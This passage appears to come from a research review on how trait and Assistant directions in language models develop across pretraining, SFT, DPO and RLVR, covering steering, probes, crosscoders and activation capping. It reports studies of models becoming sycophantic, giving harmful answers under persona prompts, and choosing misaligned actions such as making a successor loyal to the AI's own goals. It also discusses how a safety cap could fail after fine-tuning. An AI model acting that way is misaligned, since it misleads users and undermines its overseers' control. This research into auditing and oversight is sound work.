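| Humorous | Same model | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |
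| Humorous | Base model | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe trait suppression as concentrated at DPO. When each model is steered with its own vector, the effect for evil doubles at SFT and the effect for sycophancy more than doubles. Both then fall sharply at DPO, but they end no lower than in the base model. It would be just as accurate to say that SFT made the model much easier to push towards these traits and that DPO reversed most of this.

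Impoliteness is the exception, with the effect dropping from 38.1 to 2.5 at SFT. The SFT model can clearly still be rude, since the base model's impoliteness vector raises its score by 20 points. The two tests used different settings (layer 20 and a c of 0.75, against layer 16 and 0.5), so their numbers can't be compared directly. The drop probably came from a bad SFT vector, not from the model losing its capacity for rudeness by imitating polite answers. Perhaps the SFT model wrote too few rude answers to build a good vector from, or the layer was wrong. A bad vector would also explain why the effect came back at DPO, a stage unlikely to restore rudeness.

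The rows for the base model's vector are better evidence about DPO, because the vector, layer and strength stay the same from SFT onwards. The effects for evil, impoliteness and humour drop by about half between SFT and DPO, and sycophancy drops by about a fifth. RLVR then changes each effect by roughly two points or less. So something about DPO makes the model harder to steer with these vectors. SFT's role is less clear, partly because two rounds of SFT separate the base model from the SFT checkpoint.

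A model can be harder to push towards sycophancy without being less sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a user object to correct answers that these same OLMo-3 models gave to factual questions. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and stayed there after RLVR. The increase came mainly from the DPO pairs in which a large model's answer is labelled better than a small one's. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs with the labels reversed, the model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Almost none of the training examples show a user objecting to an answer, so the trait passed from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

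Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found much smaller effects of DPO on the same models. DPO raised scores on three sycophancy benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, and most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. The largest change after SFT came from RLVR, which raised agreement with users' stated opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%. The steering results don't show this increase. The two groups also disagree about how much DPO contributes, perhaps because the users in their tests apply different kinds of pressure, but neither found that DPO reduced sycophancy.

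The benchmarks measure how the model behaves without steering, while the steering effect measures how much a vector changes that behavior. If post-training has already made the model's unsteered answers more sycophantic, the vector has less room to increase sycophancy, so the steering effect could shrink for that reason alone.

In pretraining, too, a model can have a direction for a trait long before it shows the trait strongly. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of a conversation and measured how much more often the model dropped it when the user disagreed than when the user said something neutral. In OLMo-3-7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data first enters. By then, a working sycophancy vector had existed for almost 6 trillion tokens. The effect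 of steering with that vector rose only from 30.4 to 36.2 points over all of midtraining.

Huang and Cai also tested how well earlier checkpoints predict which of their 240 moral scenarios the final Instruct model gives way on under pressure. They first predicted this from a checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error disappeared when they also used where that checkpoint gives way. This removed at most 15% of the remaining error for pretraining checkpoints, 53% for the SFT model and 92% for the DPO model. Even if the base model's sycophancy direction survives post-training intact, it is therefore of little use for predicting when the finished assistant will be sycophantic.

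### Early vectors in the finished assistant

The paper's abstract combines its two main findings into the claim that vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining "remain effective for steering" the post-trained model. The results for individual checkpoints are more modest. The table below shows how much vectors from different points in pretraining raise the final Instruct model's trait scores.

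| Vector taken after | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | No vector |
| 210 billion | 5.2 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.25 trillion | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 2.97 trillion | 4.8 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 6.08 trillion (base model) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |

The earliest evil vector raises the score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but far too small to matter. No impoliteness vector has a significant effect until 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining, and the humour vectors have almost no effect at any point. Only sycophancy supports the strong version of the claim, because its earliest vector has about two thirds as much effect as its last. For the other traits, the vectors that still work on the finished assistant come from the second half of pretraining.

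Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the control vectors only when steering a model with its own vectors, not on transfer to post-trained models. Random directions had little effect on the base checkpoints, so an 11-point rise is very unlikely to be an accident. A rise of 2 or 3 points on a model with different training is harder to interpret without those controls.

They also report no cosines between base and post-trained vectors. Their geometric comparisons stop at the end of pretraining, so the claim that the direction is "never erased" by post-training rests on steering alone. The steering results can't be used to calculate the angle between the vectors. On the Instruct model, the base model's evil vector has 58% of the effect of the model's own, and the sycophancy vector 35%. These figures would equal the cosines only if the effect grew in proportion to the push along a single direction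 for each trait. The three evil vectors from different prompts don't fit that assumption. On the standard prompts, the vector from dialogues had 79% of the effect of the standard vector, though the cosine between them was under 0.5. A vector can therefore steer a model well and still point in a quite different direction from the one extracted from that model.

Vectors for other purposes behave similarly. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models' written reasoning more honest about what influenced their answers. One vector worked on other datasets even though it didn't align with the vectors from those datasets. How well a vector worked depended mostly on the setting where it was applied, and much less on where it came from. If the same is true of persona vectors, the large effects at SFT may reflect how easily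 the SFT model changes its behaviour more than the history of any direction.

A vector can represent something other than the trait it is named after. Yang and colleagues built sycophancy vectors from questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Under strong steering, the models leaned towards answering "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was to disagree. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use open-ended text, which makes this mistake less likely, but their judge could still give a high sycophancy score to text that is merely warm or enthusiastic.

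The transfer shows that the later layers of the Instruct model still respond to the base model's vectors by producing the right trait, which they wouldn't do if post-training had completely rearranged the activation space. Like any steering result, it doesn't show whether the unsteered model uses those directions or whether they would work as probes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that their result supports auditing base checkpoints instead of finished models, which would take fewer resources. But an audit that looks for traits in the activations needs probes, and they didn't test the vectors as probes.

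### The replication on Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also studied 15 published checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a second open model. The earliest comes at 210 billion of its 15 trillion training tokens (1.4%), so the experiment can't show whether traits form as early as in OLMo-3. The evil and impoliteness vectors already worked at that checkpoint. The later geometry was similar to OLMo-3's, but the vectors turned less overall, as expected if the early period of fast change was already over. Sadism again grew in the evil text, but the decline of indirectness in the sycophantic text didn't replicate.

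Sycophancy and impoliteness transferred better to the post-trained Apertus than to the post-trained OLMo-3. The final base vectors raised the sycophancy score by 29.8 points and the impoliteness score by 28.7, but with much stronger steering than in the base model. For impoliteness, the steering strength c was 0.15 in the base model and 0.7 in the post-trained one. The researchers retuned the strength for each post-trained model, which makes sense for testing whether a vector can work at all, but it means that a larger effect in Apertus doesn't show that its directions survived better.

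Evil vectors from pretraining hardly transferred to the post-trained model, and their age was not the main problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write that vectors from before 13 trillion tokens become nearly ineffective on the post-trained model, but the vectors from 13.1 and 15 trillion tokens did little better, raising the evil score by 4.8 and 4.5 points. The largest rise, 9.2 points, came from a vector at 420 billion tokens, though with c twice as high. The final base vector raised the base model's own evil score by 14 points with c at 0.2, but raised the post-trained model's by only 4.5 points, even with c raised to 0.3.

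Some of the early vectors had stopped working before post-training began. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied them to the final base model, all but one of the evil vectors from the first 2.1 trillion tokens had no significant effect, while the sycophancy vectors from the same period raised the score by 15 to 19 points. In Apertus, the evil direction seems to have moved during pretraining, and post-training later weakened its remaining effect. We can't tell whether post-training moved the direction again or made the model harder to steer toward evil text along any direction. Comparing the base vector with a new evil vector from the post-trained model, at equal strength, would distinguish the two.

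### Harmfulness directions in the same model

In a research report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked a related concept through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They computed directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They used the same prompts at every checkpoint, so changes in the directions can't come from changes in what the model writes.

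The lengths of the direction vectors and the relations between the kinds of harm settled early in pretraining, though some other properties did not. Violence, drugs and financial crime were close together, and privacy was further off. Some of that arrangement was already visible in the untrained network, which suggests that it partly reflects the words in the prompts.

The directions themselves kept changing during training. The checkpoints fall into three blocks by the cosine similarity of their directions, one for early and middle pretraining, one for late pretraining and the base model, and one for the SFT, DPO and Instruct models. Similarity is high within a block and lower between blocks. For every kind of harm, the largest single shift came between the base model and SFT. DPO and RLVR then changed the directions little.

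The directions turn a lot while the relations between them hardly change, which could happen if training rotated the activation space as a whole. Maruyama and Pace raise this possibility but leave it open. If it's right, a single map like the one Duan fitted could correct every old direction at once. However, the relations didn't stay completely fixed, since privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm at SFT. Sycophancy's relations to other traits may have changed more. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for sycophancy resemble probes for other kinds of truthfulness more closely in base models than in chat models, which a rotation of the whole space wouldn't produce.

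The steering results agree fairly well with those for persona vectors. The earliest harmfulness directions broke the model's output or failed to control it. Pretraining directions from about 100,000 steps (420 billion tokens) onwards changed how often the Instruct model refused requests, but only modestly. Directions from the SFT, DPO and Instruct models worked much better. Steering towards harmfulness made the model refuse more, sometimes almost every time, presumably because it treated ordinary requests as harmful.

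The comparison with character is limited because a harmfulness direction represents something about the user's request, while an evil persona vector represents how the model, or a character it is writing, behaves. Post-training could affect the two differently, since it teaches a model both to recognise harmful requests and to avoid being harmful itself.

Maruyama and Pace also used the directions as probes and found that those from about 80,000 steps onwards scored well at all later checkpoints, including the post-trained ones. They distrust this kind of result because, on the same test data, a direction from the untrained network separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, which it could only do by detecting particular words. Its score fell to near chance when they used pairs of prompts with the same structure.

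Refusal is closer to character. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) extracted refusal directions from base models, which do refuse some harmful requests, and from the SFT and Instruct models trained from them. The base direction had a very low cosine with the SFT and Instruct directions, and steering the post-trained models with it had only a limited effect. Together with the harmfulness results, this makes it likely that SFT also changes the direction of the persona vectors substantially. Moskvoretskii and colleagues already have persona vectors from before and after SFT, so finding the missing cosines would take only one more calculation.

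## The Assistant direction in base models and post-trained models

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, then tested whether base models have it too. They conclude that it comes mainly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI come later. We might have expected post-training to build the representation from scratch, since the Assistant is a whole character that developers train on purpose, whereas evil and sycophancy are single traits common in ordinary text. The claim about human characters is plausible, but both tests on base models use something from a post-trained model, which makes a similarity easier to find.

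### From 275 roles to one direction

Lu and colleagues studied three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) for each of 275 roles. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and a bitter one would answer differently. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the default character, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

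GPT-4.1-mini classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play (the model still called itself an AI) or no role-play. Each role vector is the average middle-layer activation over the tokens of the answers. A role could yield one vector from full role-play and another from partial role-play, so the 275 roles produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Capturing 70% of the variation among role vectors takes four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component has much the same meaning in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the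 other. The roles' positions along it correlate at above 0.92 between any two models, while the third component differs a good deal across models.

The default Assistant sits almost at the consultants' end. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, it is 0.03 from the edge on the first component and at least 0.27 from the edge on each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means,

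a = mean(h | default Assistant) − mean(h | fully played roles),

where the second term is the average of the role vectors. Its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to 45 degrees, so the two directions are clearly related but not interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older relative of Llama 3.3, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others. The difference of means still gives an axis there, but it would give one in any model, even if Assistant-likeness were a minor way in which characters differ.

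Steering along the axis changes the model's behaviour. When told to act as an economist, Qwen still introduced itself as a language model from Alibaba. With its activations steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful persona and then ask a harmful question. These produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and substantially less often with steering towards the Assistant.

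The judge counted a role as fully played only if the answer didn't mention being an AI. The axis is therefore partly the difference between text that may include "I am a large language model" and text that never does, so some of the AI identity in the post-trained axis comes from this filter.

### Two tests on base models

Lu and colleagues gave the public base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written, recorded the base version's activations and repeated the analysis. The default Assistant's answers again fell at one end of the first component. The table compares the components from the two versions and lists the roles that are among the five most extreme at the same end in both.

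| Component | Cosine, base and post-trained | Angle | Extreme roles in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.93 | 22° | Bohemian, bard, engineer |
| Second | 0.87 | 30° | Amateur, synthesizer, theorist |
| Third | 0.83 | 34° | Philosopher, tutor, instructor |

Lu and colleagues call the components nearly identical. The cosines are very high for a space with thousands of dimensions, although only three of the ten most extreme roles match on each component. They also report a cosine above 0.99 between the two vectors for every role. This may be weak evidence, because average activations from one model usually share a large common part regardless of the text. If the common part is ten times as long as the part specific to a role, two vectors have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, even if their specific parts are at right angles. The components are better evidence because Lu and colleagues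 removed the common part before computing them.

A transformer computes the same activations for a token whether it generated the token or was given it, so the comparison is a fair test of how the two versions represent this text. It shows that post-training didn't rotate the main differences between roles very far, but not how the base model would portray these characters itself. A consultant's answers and a ghost's answers differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and any competent language model would represent those differences. Even an untrained network showed part of the arrangement that Maruyama and Pace found among their harm categories.

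Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along an axis taken from the post-trained version of each. Base models don't hold conversations, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations per opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the continuations into categories.

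When steered towards the Assistant, both models wrote more often as people in supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues don't report random control vectors for this test, but a result from Llama is a partial substitute. Steering its base version along the first component, which tracks the Assistant less clearly in that model, gave ambiguous results. This suggests that the clearer shifts came from the Assistant Axis rather than from just any large push along a character-related direction.

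The test shows that the base models' later layers respond sensibly to the post-trained axis. It can't show that the axis is an important direction in the base models, or that an assistant would fall at one end of it in those models. In OLMo-3, vectors with cosines below 0.5 all made the model write evil text, so steering can succeed even when the directions differ considerably.

Other accounts of this research make a stronger claim. In its public summary, Anthropic says the researchers extracted the axis from base models and found that it looked very similar to the post-trained one. Marks and colleagues write that "the same axis exists" in the pretrained models. However, Lu and colleagues give no cosine between a base model's Assistant Axis and a post-trained one. The cosines they report are for principal components in a single model, computed from text that the post-trained version wrote.

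### What an independent extraction would add

An independent test would need text written by the base model itself. Moskvoretskii and colleagues got base models to write in character by giving them unfinished stories, and the same method could produce text in the voices of ghosts and consultants. For the Assistant, a researcher could use an older technique described by Marks and colleagues, which is to fill the prompt with sample conversations with a helpful assistant (fourteen in one early example). A base model will then continue in the same manner.

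The difference between the average assistant and the average role would then be the base model's own axis. Running the same texts through both versions of the model would separate changes in the model from changes in the writing. Steering each version with each axis would show whether both axes work in both versions. If the axes have a high cosine similarity and steer equally well, the case that the post-trained model inherited its axis from the base model becomes much stronger. If the cosine similarity is low but both axes still steer, the direction has moved, as the trait directions in OLMo-3 did during pretraining.

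An independent extraction from the base model's own writing could also produce a result that neither existing test could. Characters in that writing might differ mainly in whether they narrate or speak, with assistants somewhere in the middle. Text borrowed from the post-trained model would hide this, because that model wrote every role after it had learned to be the Assistant. The base model's assistants might also resemble fictional robots more than therapists, which would change the account of what the Assistant inherits.

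Lu and colleagues compared only base models and post-trained models. If the axis changed direction between the two, repeating the extraction on OLMo-3's intermediate checkpoints could show whether the change happened during SFT, DPO or RLVR.

### What the Assistant inherits and what post-training adds

The steering results are reasonable evidence that the Assistant inherits something from helpful people in the pretraining text. The evidence that post-training adds the AI identity is weaker. Claude sorted the speakers' purposes into ten categories, including mental health, religion and professional services, but none was for machines, so a base model that began to write as a chatbot would have been counted under "other". Chatbots were probably rare, since Lu and colleagues chose the categories after summarising the continuations, but they don't report how often chatbots appeared.

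Some of the AI identity may also come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work on Claude in which features for chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa and computer-controlled characters in video games, were often active during conversations with the Assistant. They conclude that the characters available to post-training include machines as well as people.

The role vectors may contain part of the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, in three settings: answering as itself, playing one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and writing stories about characters. They looked for features that reliably responded to the setting and steered the model with each one to see what it did.

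At the early layer, the Assistant shared 30 such features with the played roles but only one with the stories. A few features brought out the Assistant when amplified, for example by making a character admit to being an AI. At the two later layers, these features were still active during role-play but absent from stories. Only seven of them appeared at those layers, including the ones that respond mostly to the word "you" in the user's message, so the exact pattern may not hold in other models.

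This matters for the Assistant Axis because subtracting the average role from the default Assistant removes whatever they share. If a chat model playing a pirate keeps an Assistant core, the axis leaves that core out. Even if post-training created the core from nothing, a comparison of axes would show little change. Danilov and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their results don't show when the core forms.

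An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives a clearer example of something post-training adds. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model should do, one harmless and one harmful, and then stops just before the result. The model has to predict what the user will type, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't matter. In one such message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1%. Across many variants of the message, its base model treated the coin as roughly fair.

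*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) also found the effect in open models, using 400 messages balanced for task order and coin side. The base models stayed close to even odds, apart from a mild preference in the largest Qwen 2.5. Among the post-trained models, Qwen 2.5 14B put about 83% of the probability on the harmless outcome, Llama 3.1 8B about 54%, and Gemma 3 4B slightly less than half.

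In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference was absent after SFT and appeared during DPO. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same kinds of stages. Nguyen suggests that the models differ because the preference data ranks chat answers for the Instruct model and reasoning for the Think model.

These results measure behaviour, so a base model could still represent a helpful character's dislike of harm without applying it to a coin. They do suggest where an addition could go unnoticed. Nguyen converted the activations at each layer into word predictions and found almost no preference in the first half of the network. In the Qwen models, the preference emerged in roughly the last quarter. Lu and colleagues compared components at the middle layer, where the preference did not yet appear in the word predictions, although the model could already have represented it in another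 form.

### A safeguard fitted to one checkpoint

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the projection onto the axis:

h ← h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length one. If the projection is at or above the floor, nothing changes. If it is three units below, the formula adds 3v, which brings it back to the floor exactly. In Qwen they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64, and in Llama layers 56 to 71 of 80. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks.

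The cap's direction, floor and layers all come from one checkpoint of each model. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their collected answers, which they report is about the Assistant's average. If a later fine-tune left the axis in place but lowered every ordinary projection by two units, the cap would alter many harmless replies that it used to leave alone. If the fine-tune raised the projections instead, the model could drift further before the cap took effect. If the axis itself turned, the cap would hold the model to a direction that separated the Assistant from other characters less well. Lu and colleagues didn't test a cap on an updated model, so anyone who relies on one after an update would need to measure all three settings again.

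### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues see the Assistant Axis as evidence for their persona selection model. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant, and that this character's traits then largely determine how the post-trained system behaves.

The strictest version treats fine-tuning like an update on evidence. Each training answer makes the characters who would plausibly write it more likely, and the others less likely:

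P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) · P(answers | character).

For example, suppose a base model initially assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the speaker being a patient, knowledgeable consultant. If that character is twice as likely as the alternatives to write each training answer, ten answers multiply its odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and its probability rises to about one half. This changes the probabilities of the characters without requiring any new representation. Marks and colleagues think this version of the explanation is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

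If post-training mostly selects among characters learned in pretraining, trait directions should stay largely the same while the model's typical position along them shifts. A probe trained on deceptive characters in ordinary text should then detect deception by the Assistant too. This is one reason Marks and colleagues expect audits based on a model's activations to remain practical. They also cite findings that sparse autoencoders trained on base models usually work on chat models, and that a "toxic persona" latent responds to immoral characters in pretraining text and also drives misbehaviour after fine-tuning.

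Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect post-training to select from characters a model can already simulate. Post-training may teach a model little that is new, and adapting an existing character is an easy way to fit conversations with a helpful assistant. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in fine-tuning, while in another, small models appeared to learn chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. Lu and colleagues' results can't show whether it already has, because none of the models they studied was a frontier model and none used written-out reasoning in the experiments.

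Marks and colleagues also warn that their evidence may be biased, because features that a model reuses from pretraining could be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features even if the new ones mattered a great deal. The method behind the Assistant Axis has this weakness because it starts from roles that already have names in English, and the base-model test sorts its results mostly into human occupations. A new disposition that matched no familiar character would be hard to detect with either the method or the test.

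The coin-flip result is harder to explain with this account, because the preference appears in the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits could leak into everything the model predicts. Alternatively, the model as a whole may have acquired the preference, in which case studying the Assistant as a character would give an incomplete picture. Nguyen's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

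### Pretraining text about AI

If the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, changing the pretraining text about AI should change the assistant a model later becomes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

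Each test question described a situation to "an AI assistant" and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

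| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The differences between these models before any post-training show that a base model already has expectations about how an AI assistant behaves. This is evidence against the view that pretraining supplies only a helpful human character and post-training then makes that character an AI.

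Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, closely following the OLMo-3 recipe. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

In the main experiment, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining ended up better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Marks and colleagues cite this work as showing the opposite, that more descriptions of bad AI behaviour lead to a worse assistant after post-training. Some variants did show a lasting increase in misalignment when the models were trained on these documents only near the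 end of pretraining.

Selection alone doesn't obviously predict this reversal. If post-training only reweighted characters, the model that started with the most misaligned expectations should have ended with the most, unless the training worked better on it. The experiment is limited because the models are small, the test is multiple choice, each model was trained only once, and there was no reinforcement learning.

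Tice and colleagues measured behaviour, not activations, but they have released their models. Lu and colleagues propose that the Assistant Axis comes mainly from human roles such as therapist and consultant. Extracting the axis from the model trained on little text about AI would be a good test of this. If they are right, the axis should look much the same there as in the model trained on ordinary text.

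### Traits that post-trained models express, suppress and resist

Post-training could also leave a trait's direction in place but make the trait hard to bring out. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked for persona vectors for 53 traits in two post-trained open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points. A "steerable" trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points from steering. The remaining traits were "intractable", either because steering barely worked or because the model wouldn't write the examples needed to build a vector.

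All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. Six traits of a good therapist, including empathy and trustworthiness, were also natural in both. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged all six desirable. By default, neither model showed any of the ten traits that the psychologist judged undesirable. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models normally avoid, such as exaggeration and sycophancy.

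This fits the idea that the model has a helpful default character but can still produce others. But a trait that starts at 95 can rise by only five points, so a natural trait may have an effective direction that this test can't detect. Zeng and colleagues attribute the defaults largely to post-training, but they didn't examine the base models, so they couldn't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

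Zeng and colleagues could not build an evil vector directly from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil examples. They instead built the vector from the answers of a public fine-tune of the same model that does write them, then added it to the original. The original's evil score rose to an average of 61.6 at the best layer, with a standard deviation of 44, so some answers were very evil and others hardly at all. When the model still refused, it tended to do so in its written reasoning, after it had begun to plan a harmful answer.

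Safety training stops the original model from writing evil text on request, but its later layers evidently still turn this direction into such text. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that post-training has erased a trait. However, the experiment had no random or shuffled controls, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers.

This experiment applies a later model's vector to an earlier one, as Lu and colleagues did when they steered base models. Someone who monitors a model through successive updates instead needs a vector from the earlier model that still works on the later one. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of traits would survive fine-tuning.

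## What a crosscoder finds that chat training adds to Gemma 2

A crosscoder, unlike persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, doesn't start from named traits or roles. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. In their better dictionary, only 134 of 73,728 latents belong almost entirely to the chat model. An earlier training method gave 3,176 such latents for the same two models, but about two thirds of them were also present in the base model.

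The latents that Minder and colleagues describe mostly respond to particular kinds of request, such as a question about the model's own feelings or a request for harmful instructions. A crosscoder can't show whether chat training created these latents, because it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. A separate study of Gemma 2 2B suggests that refusal is built at least partly from features that existed before chat training.

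### Dictionaries before crosscoders

The first evidence that chat training adds little came from ordinary sparse autoencoders. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B also worked well on the chat version, and they got a similar result with Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The method failed on Gemma v1 2B, which they attribute to chat training that changed the weights unusually much. The dictionaries also failed on fewer than 1% of activations, mostly at the marker that opens a text, where the values are extremely large. They left these activations out of most of their averages. They could repair the Mistral dictionary by training it on 5 million more tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one.

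The two residual streams are so similar that it was unclear why the chat model refuses requests that the base model doesn't.

Three months later, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues designed it to follow features through the layers of one model, then used it to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. Out of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways. They also couldn't readily interpret most of the features specific to one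 model, which later turned out to be partly due to the training method.

### One encoding and two directions

For each token, a crosscoder takes the activation vectors of both models at the same layer and computes a single number for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j).

The vectors e_j are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most latents are inactive on most tokens. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations from the same numbers but with separate directions:

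ĥ^base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base and ĥ^chat = Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + b^chat.

Because the two reconstructions share f_j, a latent has to be active on the same tokens in both models, and in the same proportions. The original method trains the crosscoder to minimise the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty,

λ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖),

which discourages it from using many latents at once. This is an L1 penalty, meaning that the cost grows in proportion to the size of each contribution.

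Lindsey and colleagues penalized the sum of the two lengths because this helps expose features that belong to one model. Suppose a latent has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Cutting the 0.1 to zero reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead treated both directions as one long vector, the reduction would be only 0.005, because √(1² + 0.1²) is about 1.005. Summing the lengths therefore creates much stronger pressure during training to remove a direction that is barely used in one model.

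Researchers then sort the latents by comparing the two lengths. Minder and colleagues use the score

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)),

which is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. They call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, base-only at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. Under these cut-offs, a chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

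### How the penalty makes old concepts look new

The penalty can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model's activations and 1 in the base model's, its latent has f = 1 whenever the concept is present, and λ = 2. If the latent's direction has length x in a model where the concept has strength s, the loss is (s − x)² + 2x, which is lowest at x = s − 1. The penalty therefore shortens the chat direction from 3 to 2 and the base direction from 1 to 0. The score rises from 0.83 to 1, and the concept appears to be absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

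The other error, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. If its strength is 1 in each, a single shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that are active together, one with a direction only in the chat model and one with a direction only in the base model. Their penalties are 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, also totalling 2, and the reconstruction is identical. Because the loss is the same either way, a researcher could wrongly conclude that chat training added one concept and removed another.

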